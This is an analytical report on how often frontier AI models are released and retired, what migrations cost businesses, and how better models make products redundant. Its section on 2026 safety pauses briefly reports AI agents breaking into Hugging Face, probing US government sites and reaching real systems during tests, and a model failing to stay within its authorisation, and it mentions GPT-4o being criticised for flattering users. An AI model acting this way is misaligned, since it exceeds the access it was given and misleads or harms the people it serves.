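These numbers could reasonably be slightly different, depending on which models are counted. OpenAI's five for 2026 are GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, excluding GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised coding model. Anthropic's eight are five versions of Opus and three of the more capable Fable. Counting only Fable would give Anthropic three releases in five months.

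Meta's releases have been much less regular. It released the first Llama in February 2023 and the next versions after gaps of about 5, 9, 3 and 8 months. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, and Muse Spark, the first model in a new line, followed a year later.

The busiest period so far was November 2026. According to TecAdmin (2026), a website for system administrators, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available on the 10th, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. A firm that spent two weeks choosing between the first two would have had to start again to include the third.

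### How long a model stays on top

GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, and no model since has led for as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, that the lead has changed hands 17 times since, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

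GPT-4's long lead partly reflects how far ahead it started. Rivals needed a year to match it, and OpenAI had little reason to hurry.

The lead changed again in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, and he expected it to remain so at least until OpenAI's next release. In November, PYMNTS reported that Fable 5.2 had passed Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65. That index combines a different set of tests from Epoch AI's, so its changes of lead can't simply be added to the 17.

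### Faster progress or smaller steps

The top ECI score rose by 36.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. The lead changed 17 times, for an average gain of about 2.1 points per change. By comparison, GPT-4 scored 13 points more than a 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up from about 8 index points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, but this explains only part of why new leaders appeared more often. They became about seven times as frequent, going from one a year to one every seven weeks, while the index rose only about twice as fast. The rest of the increase came from smaller improvements, with each new leader beating the previous one by about a quarter as much as before.

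When more companies compete, the gap between one leading model and the next can shrink even if each company improves at the same rate and releases as often as before. Suppose one company improves its models by 15 points a year and releases one every six months, so each release gains 7.5 points. If two equally good rivals do the same, and the three companies' releases are evenly spaced, a new leader appears every two months and beats the previous one by 2.5 points. The frontier still rises by 15 points a year. A customer who stays with one company gets two improvements of 7.5 points a year, while one who always switches to the leader gets six of 2.5 points.

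Some of the 17 changes of leader may not have been real. Claude Fable 5's score has a 90 per cent interval more than 6 points wide, about three times the average step of 2.1 points. If two models' true scores differ by that average step, and each measured score has an independent error with a 6-point interval, the weaker model will score higher about one time in five. Epoch AI's list of leaders therefore probably includes a few models that were tied for first place or slightly behind.

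### Why published counts disagree

The published counts of AI releases differ mainly because their authors count different things.

*एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counts every significant proprietary model, including smaller variants, and finds 44 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026, 12 of them between 7 October and 18 November. *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), a blog post by the company SwiftAlerts, counts only flagship models and major new versions. It also finds 44, but from five developers over three and a half years.

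Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) is an automatically generated report based on a public release tracker, and it warns that it may contain errors. It covers language models from ten developers, including small models and models that anyone can download.

| Source | What counts as a release | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keenable | Any public language model from ten developers | 2025 | 84 |
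| Amar Ujala | Any significant proprietary model from four companies | 2026, to 18 November | 44 |
| SwiftAlerts | A flagship or major new version from five developers | January 2023 to June 2026 | 44 |
| The Decoder, from Epoch AI's data | A change of lead on the ECI | February 2024 to mid-2026 | 17 |

Small variants add the most to the broad counts. Amar Ujala counts 14 OpenAI models in 2026, nearly three times the main-line count above. Three of them are versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. Google has 11, and six of the seven it released before Gemini 4 were from the cheaper Flash and Flash-Lite lines.

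Sometimes two releases are the same model. According to TecAdmin, Claude Mythos 5.2 is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, for organisations that Anthropic has verified. Google's releases have also become harder to follow because it replaced "Pro" and "Flash" with the names of chemical elements and materials. It is no longer obvious that Hydrogen succeeds Flash.

Staged access can make one launch look like several to anyone counting announcements. Google let cyber defenders try Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, about two weeks before its general release. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and "GPT-6 and Intelligent UI for everyone" on 7 October.

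Strict counts also have problems. SwiftAlerts says it leaves out point releases, but it includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It also lists no Meta releases in the year to June 2026, which overlooks Muse Spark.

In Keenable's figures, releases rose from 21 in 2023 to 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025, but the first seven months of 2026 imply only about 94 for the full year. The number of releases is growing much more slowly, though the ECI has kept its pace. Keenable also tracked the average gap between the last five leaders on another benchmark index, which fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. Leads may have become a little longer again in 2026, even as the number of releases kept growing.

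### What makes developers release so often

Competition is the simplest explanation for frequent releases. A company with a slightly better model has little reason to wait for a large improvement if a rival may take its customers in the meantime. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that each new version of Claude has boosted sales.

Developers can also improve a model with more reinforcement learning, without pretraining a new one, as OpenAI did with o1 and o3. This skips the longest and most expensive part of development, so a company can release several updates while it prepares its next base model.

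AI itself may be speeding up the engineering. In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, suggested that if AI could improve itself even weakly, the companies benefiting should ship faster. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts tested the idea with its own count of releases and found that Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled since 2023 and OpenAI's had more than doubled.

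The evidence since then is mixed. By the count of main-line models above, Anthropic released models much faster in 2026, but OpenAI only slightly faster. Google, which Mollick had left out, released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks that autumn. SwiftAlerts also concedes that more money, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same pattern.

### How short the development loop can get

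Ord calls the time needed to go once round the loop of AI improving AI its generation time. Ord lists loops that work through better chips, better pretraining, fine-tuning and better scaffolding, and each of these has its own generation time. The quantity differs from the doubling time:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(new capability / old capability)

If a loop takes six months and quadruples capability, the doubling time is three months. If later loops multiply capability by 16, the doubling time falls to six weeks, though each loop still takes six months. So a shrinking doubling time doesn't prove that developers are completing each loop faster. If a loop has a minimum duration, capability can't grow faster than it would if every loop took that minimum.

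Companies work on several models at once, so the gap between releases doesn't show how long each model takes to develop. TecAdmin lists a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training information ends, for some of the November models. For GPT-6.2 Astra it is 18 May 2026, six months before release. For Fable 5.2 it is June, four to five and a half months before release. If six months is typical at OpenAI, and the company releases a main-line model about every two months, it must have about three in progress at a time.

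These intervals are only a rough guide. A developer may start pretraining long after it finishes collecting text, or use the same base model for several releases. A post-training update could take far less than six months.

Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, according to Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Faster engineering can't eliminate that time. Suppose a six-month development cycle includes two months of training and one month of safety testing. If AI made all the other work ten times as fast, the cycle would still take 3.3 months. To get below three months, the developer would have to train on more chips, use less computation or test less.

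### What the safety pauses changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their work in 2026 for safety or security reasons. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, says the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. GPT-6 Astra still came out on 3 September, 56 days after GPT-5.6.

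In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government sites. Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

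GPT-6.2 Astra arrived on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra could have come out on any day in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new flagship. That delay is significant by 2026 standards but short compared with the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

OpenAI also continued to release less capable models, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. GPT-6.2 Astra came out a few weeks late with tighter cybersecurity safeguards, which OpenAI says block some legitimate security work. For some customers, these restrictions may matter more than the delay.

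Anthropic paused only some of its training, although the headline of NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* suggests a wider halt. According to the article, Anthropic delayed pretraining one new base model for more than a month to protect it against theft. It also suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after models reached real computer systems during testing.

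Despite this, Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1. A delay at the start of pretraining affects releases only months later, when the model would have been ready. If Anthropic's loop takes about five months, the gap in releases would appear in 2027, and post-training updates to existing models could fill it.

So far, safety decisions have moved individual releases by weeks but haven't visibly reduced the number of releases per year. A longer pause would probably need coordination. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own, and TechCentral.ie quotes the prospectus's warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors.

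According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus also describes Anthropic's core plan as having AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes a warning that the approach may advance capabilities faster than the company can develop matching safety measures.

### What Anthropic tells investors

In its account of Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old. This is the closest figure to a model's lifespan in press accounts of the prospectus.

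Anthropic's growth could explain most of this figure, even if customers don't abandon older models almost at once. Revenue rose by 145 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 45 per cent in the third, so third-quarter revenue was about 3.6 times that of the first. If every first-quarter customer had kept spending the same amount on the same models, and all the growth had gone to newer ones, the newer models would have accounted for 72 per cent of third-quarter revenue. If the reported 80 per cent covers that quarter, a modest amount of switching would explain the difference.

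Losing the lead may still cost a company revenue. Mowshowitz attributes much of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when customers liked its models less than its rivals'. But GPT-6 Astra, the rival model he singles out, was available for less than a month of that quarter. Other possible causes he mentions are concerns about how Anthropic retains Fable users' data and lower AI use in summer.

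The prospectus warns that differences between advanced models "may narrow". If they do, being first will matter less, and customers will choose on price, speed or reliability. Epoch AI estimates, according to TechCentral.ie, that models anyone can download trail closed ones by about four months on average. A typical leader keeps first place for seven weeks, so customers can run a comparable model on their own computers about ten weeks after it loses the lead.

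## How model retirement and changed behaviour shorten a product's life

A model that loses the lead after seven weeks usually stays available for about another year. Then its developer retires it, and every product that still uses it has to change or stop working. These products reach the model through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's for a fee. Anthropic would like to keep every model available, but its costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

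### How long models stay in service

The table is based mainly on OpenAI's *Deprecations*, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's *Gemini deprecations*. The dates for Claude 1.0 come from endoflife.date, and the latest Google dates come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements. All dates are for the API.

| Model | Released | Notice | Retirement | Months in service | Days of notice |
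|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 6 July 2023 | 4 January 2024 | 43 | 182 |
| GPT-4, first version | 14 March 2023 | 26 September 2025 | 26 March 2026 | 36 | 181 |
| Claude 1.0 | 14 March 2023 | 4 September 2024 | 6 November 2024 | 20 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 22 | 189 |
| GPT-4o, first version | 13 May 2024 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 29 | 184 |
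| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 18 February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 16 | 103 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 27 February 2025 | 14 April 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 4.5 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 17 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 12 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 | 183 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 2 | 14 |

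Service lives at OpenAI have shortened, from 36 months for GPT-4 to 16 for GPT-5. But the comparison is biased, because any model released in 2025 that already has a retirement date must have a fairly short life. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, still had no retirement date in mid-November 2026. If OpenAI gives six months' notice, GPT-5.2 will be available for at least 17 months, so the decline may be levelling off.

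Anthropic's record is better evidence because nearly all its 2025 models now have a retirement date. All except the small Haiku 4.5 will have been available for about 12 to 14 months, compared with 20 months for Claude 1.0.

The lifespans of Google's stable models grew slightly for a while, and then some became very short. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and replaced it on 8 October, the same day it announced the change. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google described in October as its most capable model, will be available for nine weeks. Google reduces the disruption by redirecting requests for a retired model to a newer one, whereas Anthropic's API returns an error.

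In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was retiring its Codex coding models. It later settled on about six months' notice for its main models. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude Opus 3, but its notice periods have since fallen to roughly its 60-day minimum.

### Promised minimums and actual lives

For each current model, Anthropic lists a date before which it does not expect to retire the model, normally a year after release. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is 9 November 2027. The dates are tentative, but they are the closest thing to a guaranteed minimum life that any of the three companies offers across its main models. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly its minimum, and Opus 4.5 will last about two months longer than its own.

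OpenAI does not promise to keep a model available for any minimum period, but it says it gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. On 14 October 2026, however, it gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and the remaining versions of GPT-4o, without stating a reason in its schedule. Preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice.

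A model can also run well past the retirement date first announced for it. In June 2023, OpenAI said it would retire the first version of GPT-4 in June 2024 at the earliest, and it kept the model running for 21 months after that.

Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how little customers can rely on such dates, since a model can be retired later or sooner than its provider led them to expect. Google first planned to retire it in June 2026, then moved the date to 16 October at the earliest. On 18 September, Google restricted the 2.5 models to people who had already used them, but said they were "not deprecated" and would continue until further notice. Forty-five days later it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro, leaving customers who had believed that statement only 29 days to prepare, although the model remained available for more than five months after its original retirement date.

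A product runs on a model for less time than the model is available, because the firm has to choose the model and build on it first. Suppose a firm chooses a model three months after its release and spends three months building on it. If the model is retired 12 months after release, the product has six months before it must move to another model. With 60 days' notice, the firm learns of the retirement about four months after launch.

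### From the notice to a working replacement

Developers announce a model's retirement by email and on their website, and customers have to work out which dates apply to them. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host. Patel (2026), in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, asked whether a notice from OpenAI also covered Microsoft's cloud, because he needed to switch before his live product failed. Companies that build on these models may have to warn their own customers too. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told customers of the automation service that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would stop working.

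The firm then has to choose a successor, and the recommended one can change while the firm is still testing. OpenAI originally recommended replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5, according to *Clarification needed*, a thread on its developer forum. By August it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol, and by mid-November GPT-6.1 Sol. Sometimes there is no suitable successor. A developer whose family wellness app must process data in Canada found that the recommended Gemini models ran only in global, US or EU locations (*Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*).

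For the next step, testing, OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to the old and new models and compare their answers, speed and cost. Customers who ran such tests on OpenAI's Evals platform also had to move the tests, because OpenAI scheduled the platform to close on 30 November 2026.

Developers often have to rewrite prompts and tool calls when a model changes. In September, Google released a new version of its Antigravity coding agent, whose built-in tools had different names and inputs, and planned to shut down the old version 18 days later. The old agent rewrote a whole file to change one line, while the new one specifies which lines to replace. Any product that ran those tools on its own computers had to handle the new format.

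A company that has fine-tuned a model, by training it further on its own examples, may lose that work. OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions along with the model they are based on. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers can't start new training jobs on its self-service platform. A firm with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose it on 14 January and won't be able to train a replacement there.

Cost and speed can change even if the price per token doesn't. According to Releasebot's copy of Google's notice, Gemini 4 Carbon costs the same per token as Argon but may use more thinking tokens. At $20 per million output tokens, a reply of 2,000 tokens costs 4 cents and one of 3,000 costs 6. The longer reply also takes more time, and a product with a 30-second limit might time out before it arrives.

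Replacing the model in a regulated product may require new approval. In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the Food and Drug Administration has already authorised a plan for it. The agency aims to decide most such applications within 90 days. Anthropic's 60-day notice of a model's retirement could therefore run out before the agency decides, even if the maker applied on the first day.

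Migration work is hardest to justify for small products that nobody was planning to change. A team with several engineers can spare two weeks a year for it, but a tool that one employee built and then left alone may not be worth that much of anyone's time. If nobody migrates the tool, it stops working when the provider retires its model.

### Why a better model can break a working product

An average score doesn't show which requests a model gets right. Suppose an old model handles 900 of a product's 1,000 typical requests and a new one handles 940. The new model might fix 80 failures and introduce 40 new ones. It is better overall, but about one in 22 requests that used to work now fails, and customers may have built their routines around those requests.

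Developers also adapt their products to a model's weaknesses. If a model often fails to search a database, they may repeat the instruction several times in the prompt. A successor that follows instructions more closely could then search the database even when a user only says hello, making the product slower and more expensive.

The best-known study of changes in model behaviour is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions on several kinds of task. In their first results, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

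Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in the first test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test had measured a change in the model's usual answer. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou repeated the comparison with composite numbers included, accuracy fell from 84 per cent for the March version to 51 per cent for the June version, about what guessing would give. The coding test had a different problem. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers counted this as a failure without checking whether the code was correct.

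The criticism weakens the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but it matters less to someone running a product. Software that ran GPT-4's replies directly as code would have failed in June because of the formatting marks, however good the code was.

Later studies tested for such regressions more directly. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi and colleagues, 2025) compared models that write Python code and found that GPT-4o, though generally the stronger model, was up to 50 per cent worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo at handling missing imports, the lines that load code from elsewhere. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) followed a business search product, Tursio, through several GPT upgrades. The upgrades made its behaviour less consistent, and the team restored its reliability by redesigning the prompts and building migration tests. The fix was tested on one product by people who work on it,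 so the result doesn't show how much effort other products would need.

### A removed setting

Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each token. If the model gives token i a score zᵢ, the probability of choosing it at temperature T is:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a product sorts invoices, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives one borderline invoice an 80 per cent probability of being "travel" and 20 per cent of being "entertainment". At a temperature of 0.5, the split becomes 94 to 6. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always chooses "travel". Many developers set the temperature to zero so that the same document gets the same answer each time.

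Anthropic removed the temperature, top_p and top_k settings from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. In earlier API versions, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any value other than the default for these settings. A firm moving its invoice sorter from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 would get an error on every request that set the temperature to zero.

The firm can stop the errors by deleting one line, but the answers may then become less consistent. If the new model gives the same probabilities and samples from them at T = 1, it will put the borderline invoice under "entertainment" in about one run in five. If 5 per cent of invoices are like this, about 1 per cent of all invoices will be put in the less likely category on any run. An accountant who processes the same batch twice may get different category totals.

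Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead. A rule such as "classify client dinners while travelling as travel" would help with cases the firm has thought of. The firm could also run each invoice three times and take the majority answer, which would cut the chance of getting "entertainment" from 20 per cent to about 10 per cent, at three times the cost.

Google deprecated the same three settings in July, so a firm that switched from Claude to a recent Gemini model to keep them would not have solved the problem for long.

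### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was popular for its conversational style, which capability benchmarks don't measure. OpenAI first removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, paying customers protested so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours. OpenAI (2026) explained some of these customers needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model.

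On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the company said it was retiring the model because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on any given day. If ChatGPT had 100 million users one day, that would still be 100,000 people.

Some users organised as the #keep4o movement. Its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision to withdraw GPT-4o a "calculated breach of trust" and complained that OpenAI had broken a promise to give plenty of notice. VentureBeat had earlier described a critic's opposing argument that GPT-4o flattered people and reinforced their delusions, so their determination to save it was a sign of the danger. Both complaints can be fair, because a company may have good reason to withdraw a model that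 some people depend on too much, and those same people may most need time to adjust.

Someone who builds a personal routine in ChatGPT can lose a model long before a company that pays for the API does. Some versions of GPT-4o were to remain in the API until January 2027, 11 months after the model left ChatGPT. The gap is even larger for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, only four months after its release. OpenAI doesn't plan to retire it from the API until April 2027.

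### OpenAI and Cursor

A product can also lose a model that other customers can still buy. Cursor is a coding assistant that lets programmers choose between models. In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, the start-up that makes Cursor, for $60 billion, and completed the purchase in August. OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (28 August 2026) that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed a cut-off date of 12 November.

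OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before. Shah and Kalia report for Reuters that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI says 76 days was the most notice the contract allowed.

OpenAI also had a commercial interest, since its own coding product, Codex, competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision turns access to models into a competitive weapon. The public evidence can't show how much each motive mattered. Either way, another firm that depends on OpenAI faces a similar risk, because it could lose access to the models if it is sold.

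IDC says programmers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor after the planned cut-off by connecting their own API accounts. But Cursor would lose the contractual right to future models such as GPT-6 Astra, and its customers would have to arrange and pay for OpenAI access separately.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest precaution is to request a fixed version of a model. Google's "gemini-flash-latest" moved to a different model in January 2026 and again in May, so a product using that name could suddenly behave differently even if its developers had changed nothing. A version with a date in its name normally stays the same until the provider retires it. However, a firm that skips several releases must later deal with all their changes at once.

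Customers can sometimes keep using a fixed model version after its official retirement date. OpenAI may sell them dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown, and Google's cloud service offers Extended Lifecycle Access for some older Gemini models. These arrangements suit products with slow approval processes, but a small firm may not be able to afford them.

Automated tests make every migration safer, but good ones need many examples. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95 to 93 per cent, a firm needs about 2,200 test requests for each model, or fewer if both models attempt the same ones. At 5 cents each, the requests cost $110 per model. If a program can mark the answers, the firm can repeat the test whenever it likes. If a lawyer needs five minutes for each answer, marking one model takes more than 180 hours. Testing is therefore most expensive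 for products that need expert marking, which are also those where a subtle mistake does most harm.

Using several suppliers protects against a dispute like Cursor's or a sudden retirement, but it multiplies the routine work. If every model lasts 13 months, a product that uses one model needs about 0.9 migrations a year, while one that keeps three ready needs about 2.8. Each model needs its own prompts and tests, and a backup that nobody has tested recently may fail when the firm needs it. A second supplier is probably worth having if an outage of a few weeks would ruin the business, but is harder to justify for an internal tool.

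A company can avoid a retirement date only by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download. It can run its own copy for as long as it has suitable computers and the licence allows. Renting eight chips at $2 an hour each costs about $140,000 a year, whether or not anyone is using them. The same money would buy more than nine billion output tokens from Gemini 4 Neon at $15 per million, ignoring the cost of input. Running a copy therefore makes financial sense mainly for a company with heavy, steady use, or one that must keep its data or its approved software unchanged.

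The company also takes on maintenance and security, and its model will not improve unless someone replaces it. The lack of improvement matters little for sorting invoices, a task that hardly changes from year to year, but it is a serious problem for a coding assistant, because customers can quickly try a rival built on a newer model.

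## How a better model can replace the product built on its predecessor

A product can keep working after every model retirement and still lose its customers, because a better model may remove the reason to pay for it. The new model may do on its own what the product's scaffolding helped the old one do. The company that makes the model may start selling the same function itself. Cheap access to good models may also let rivals rebuild the product for much less than it originally cost. These causes often overlap, and companies also fail for ordinary reasons, so it is usually hard to tell how much damage a particular release did.

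### When the model no longer needs the help

Many of the first AI products depended on prompts that their makers had tuned at length for one subject. Breunig (2025), in *Will the Model Eat Your Stack?*, recalls that this tuning was worth doing because GPT-3.5-era models were powerful but picky. GPT-4-level models then managed many of the same jobs with one casual prompt. "Subsumption window" is Breunig's term for the time between a product's launch and the arrival of a model that can copy its main function.

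Allen Pike, who works with teams building on language models, gives the example of tools that put a model's output into JSON, a standard data format. In 2024, he thought anyone selling one was probably finished.

A better model can improve a product and also remove its advantage over competitors. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, the head of Lovable, a tool that builds apps from written instructions, reported that the new model fixed most of his product's errors. Breunig points out that Lovable's competitors got the same benefit. If half of Lovable's value had come from handling those errors better than its competitors did, it would have lost that half when the new model was released.

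Notion Mail comes closest to a dated example. Notion launched the AI email program in April 2025 and scheduled its closure for 22 September 2026, about 17 months later. Forristal reports in *The AI graveyard* that the company had noticed users handing their inboxes to separate AI agents instead. But a new email program also has to compete with Gmail and Outlook, and Forristal gives no user numbers, so Notion Mail may already have been struggling when users turned to agents. Good evidence of better models replacing products this way is scarce, probably because few companies announce that a new model has made their prompts unnecessary.

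### When the model's developer becomes the competitor

The best-documented case is Jasper, which sold marketing text written by OpenAI's GPT-3. According to Asplund's *AI writing goes enterprise*, Jasper's annual recurring revenue (what current subscriptions would bring in over a year if nobody joined or left) had reached $72 million by November 2022, up 70 per cent. That month, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Customers paying Jasper about $50 a month could now get similar text from ChatGPT for free, or for $20 a month with the premium version. Asplund describes Jasper's revenue as flat or falling afterwards.

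By the following summer, Jasper had cut its 2023 forecast of $140 million in recurring revenue by at least 30 per cent, Mascarenhas (2023) reports in *Sources*. It also cut its internal valuation by a fifth, from $1.5 billion. The company laid off staff in July, nine months after raising $125 million.

ChatGPT explains only part of the $42 million cut. The original forecast required revenue to almost double in about a year, which many companies fail to do even without competition from OpenAI. Revenue of $98 million, the forecast after the 30 per cent cut, would still have been a third more than in November 2022. Asplund also lists other causes, including many imitators and the writing tools that Microsoft, Google, Notion and Grammarly added to software people already used. These competitors would have taken some of Jasper's customers even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

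Jasper didn't disappear, either. Contrary Research reports that more than 100,000 teams used it in February 2024, 15 months after ChatGPT's release. The next big model, GPT-4, helped Jasper and its competitor Copy.ai. It could read much longer documents and reason better, so they could move from selling individuals a way to write paragraphs to selling companies tools for whole marketing and sales processes. OpenAI's decision to sell directly to the public hurt Jasper more than any improvement in the underlying model did.

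Relay, a five-year-old service for automating email and other office tasks, closed in August 2026. Forristal attributes the closure to OpenAI, Google and other large platforms building similar automation into their products, though she gives no revenue figures.

An AI developer can take a small company's customers before the developer's model can do the company's work. Ryze sold an AI agent that managed advertising accounts on Google and Meta, and it had gained several hundred paying clients in two months. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude and a rival agent, Manus, gained connections to Meta's advertising system. Hindustan Times' *‘Claude killed my startup’* quotes Ryze's co-founder, Ira Bodnar, as saying the share of successful sales pitches fell from 70 to 20 per cent. Yet Claude could only analyse the adverts, not change them, and it had no access to Google's system. Bodnar expected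 it to gain these abilities within months, and her potential customers may have expected the same.

She is a founder reporting her own figures in a post written to attract attention, and the article doesn't include the number of pitches used to calculate either percentage. She also said the existing business would be fine because Ryze had already begun building more complicated systems for agencies with hundreds of accounts.

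### When rivals rent the same model

Copy.ai, which sold much the same service as Jasper, shows how easily a rival can enter a market when both companies buy access to the same model. Its recurring revenue grew by 346 per cent to $10 million by November 2022. It didn't have to train a language model because OpenAI would sell it the same GPT-3 that Jasper used. Demand at first grew fast enough for both companies, but they ran into trouble when growth stopped and they had many near-identical competitors.

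Building the rest of the product has become cheaper too. According to RevenueCat's *State of Subscription Apps 2026*, the number of new subscription apps rose from about 2,000 in January 2022 to more than 14,700 in January 2026. The steepest rise on Apple's store began in early 2025, when AI coding tools were spreading. UNC Kenan-Flagler describes a study of nearly 95,000 American start-ups in which those most exposed to generative AI cut employment by about 8 per cent after ChatGPT's release but still raised money and reached their milestones.

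But most of these new apps haven't taken much business from established ones. Apps launched before 2020 still earned 69 per cent of subscription revenue in January 2026, while those launched in 2025 or later earned 3 per cent. The new apps have had less time to find customers, and the figures cover all subscription apps, including fitness and dating apps that no language model could replace. Still, if cheap copying alone could ruin a product, the older apps should have lost far more by now.

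### Why more releases need not mean shorter lives

Suppose each major release has a 5 per cent chance of making a product redundant, whatever happened before. On average it takes 1/0.05, or 20, releases for this to happen. If a major release comes every seven weeks, the product's expected life is 140 weeks, or about two years and eight months. In general:

expected life = time between releases / chance of redundancy per release

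Doubling the number of model releases per year halves a product's expected life only if each release remains as likely to replace the product as before. If developers divide the same yearly progress into twice as many releases, each should be about half as likely to replace the product, and its expected life stays the same.

| Pattern of releases | Weeks between releases | Chance of redundancy at each | Expected life (weeks) |
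|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 7 | 5% | 140 |
| Twice as many, each as large as before | 3.5 | 5% | 70 |
| Same yearly progress in twice as many steps | 3.5 | 2.5% | 140 |
| One large release a year | 52 | 20% | 260 |

One large release a year roughly matches GPT-4's time in the lead, and the starting example matches the smaller, more frequent steps since then. If the chance that a release replaces the product is proportional to the size of the step, steps a quarter as large cut that chance from 20 to 5 per cent. Because releases are also seven times as frequent, progress is faster overall, and the product's expected life falls from 260 to 140 weeks, a big reduction but far less than sevenfold.

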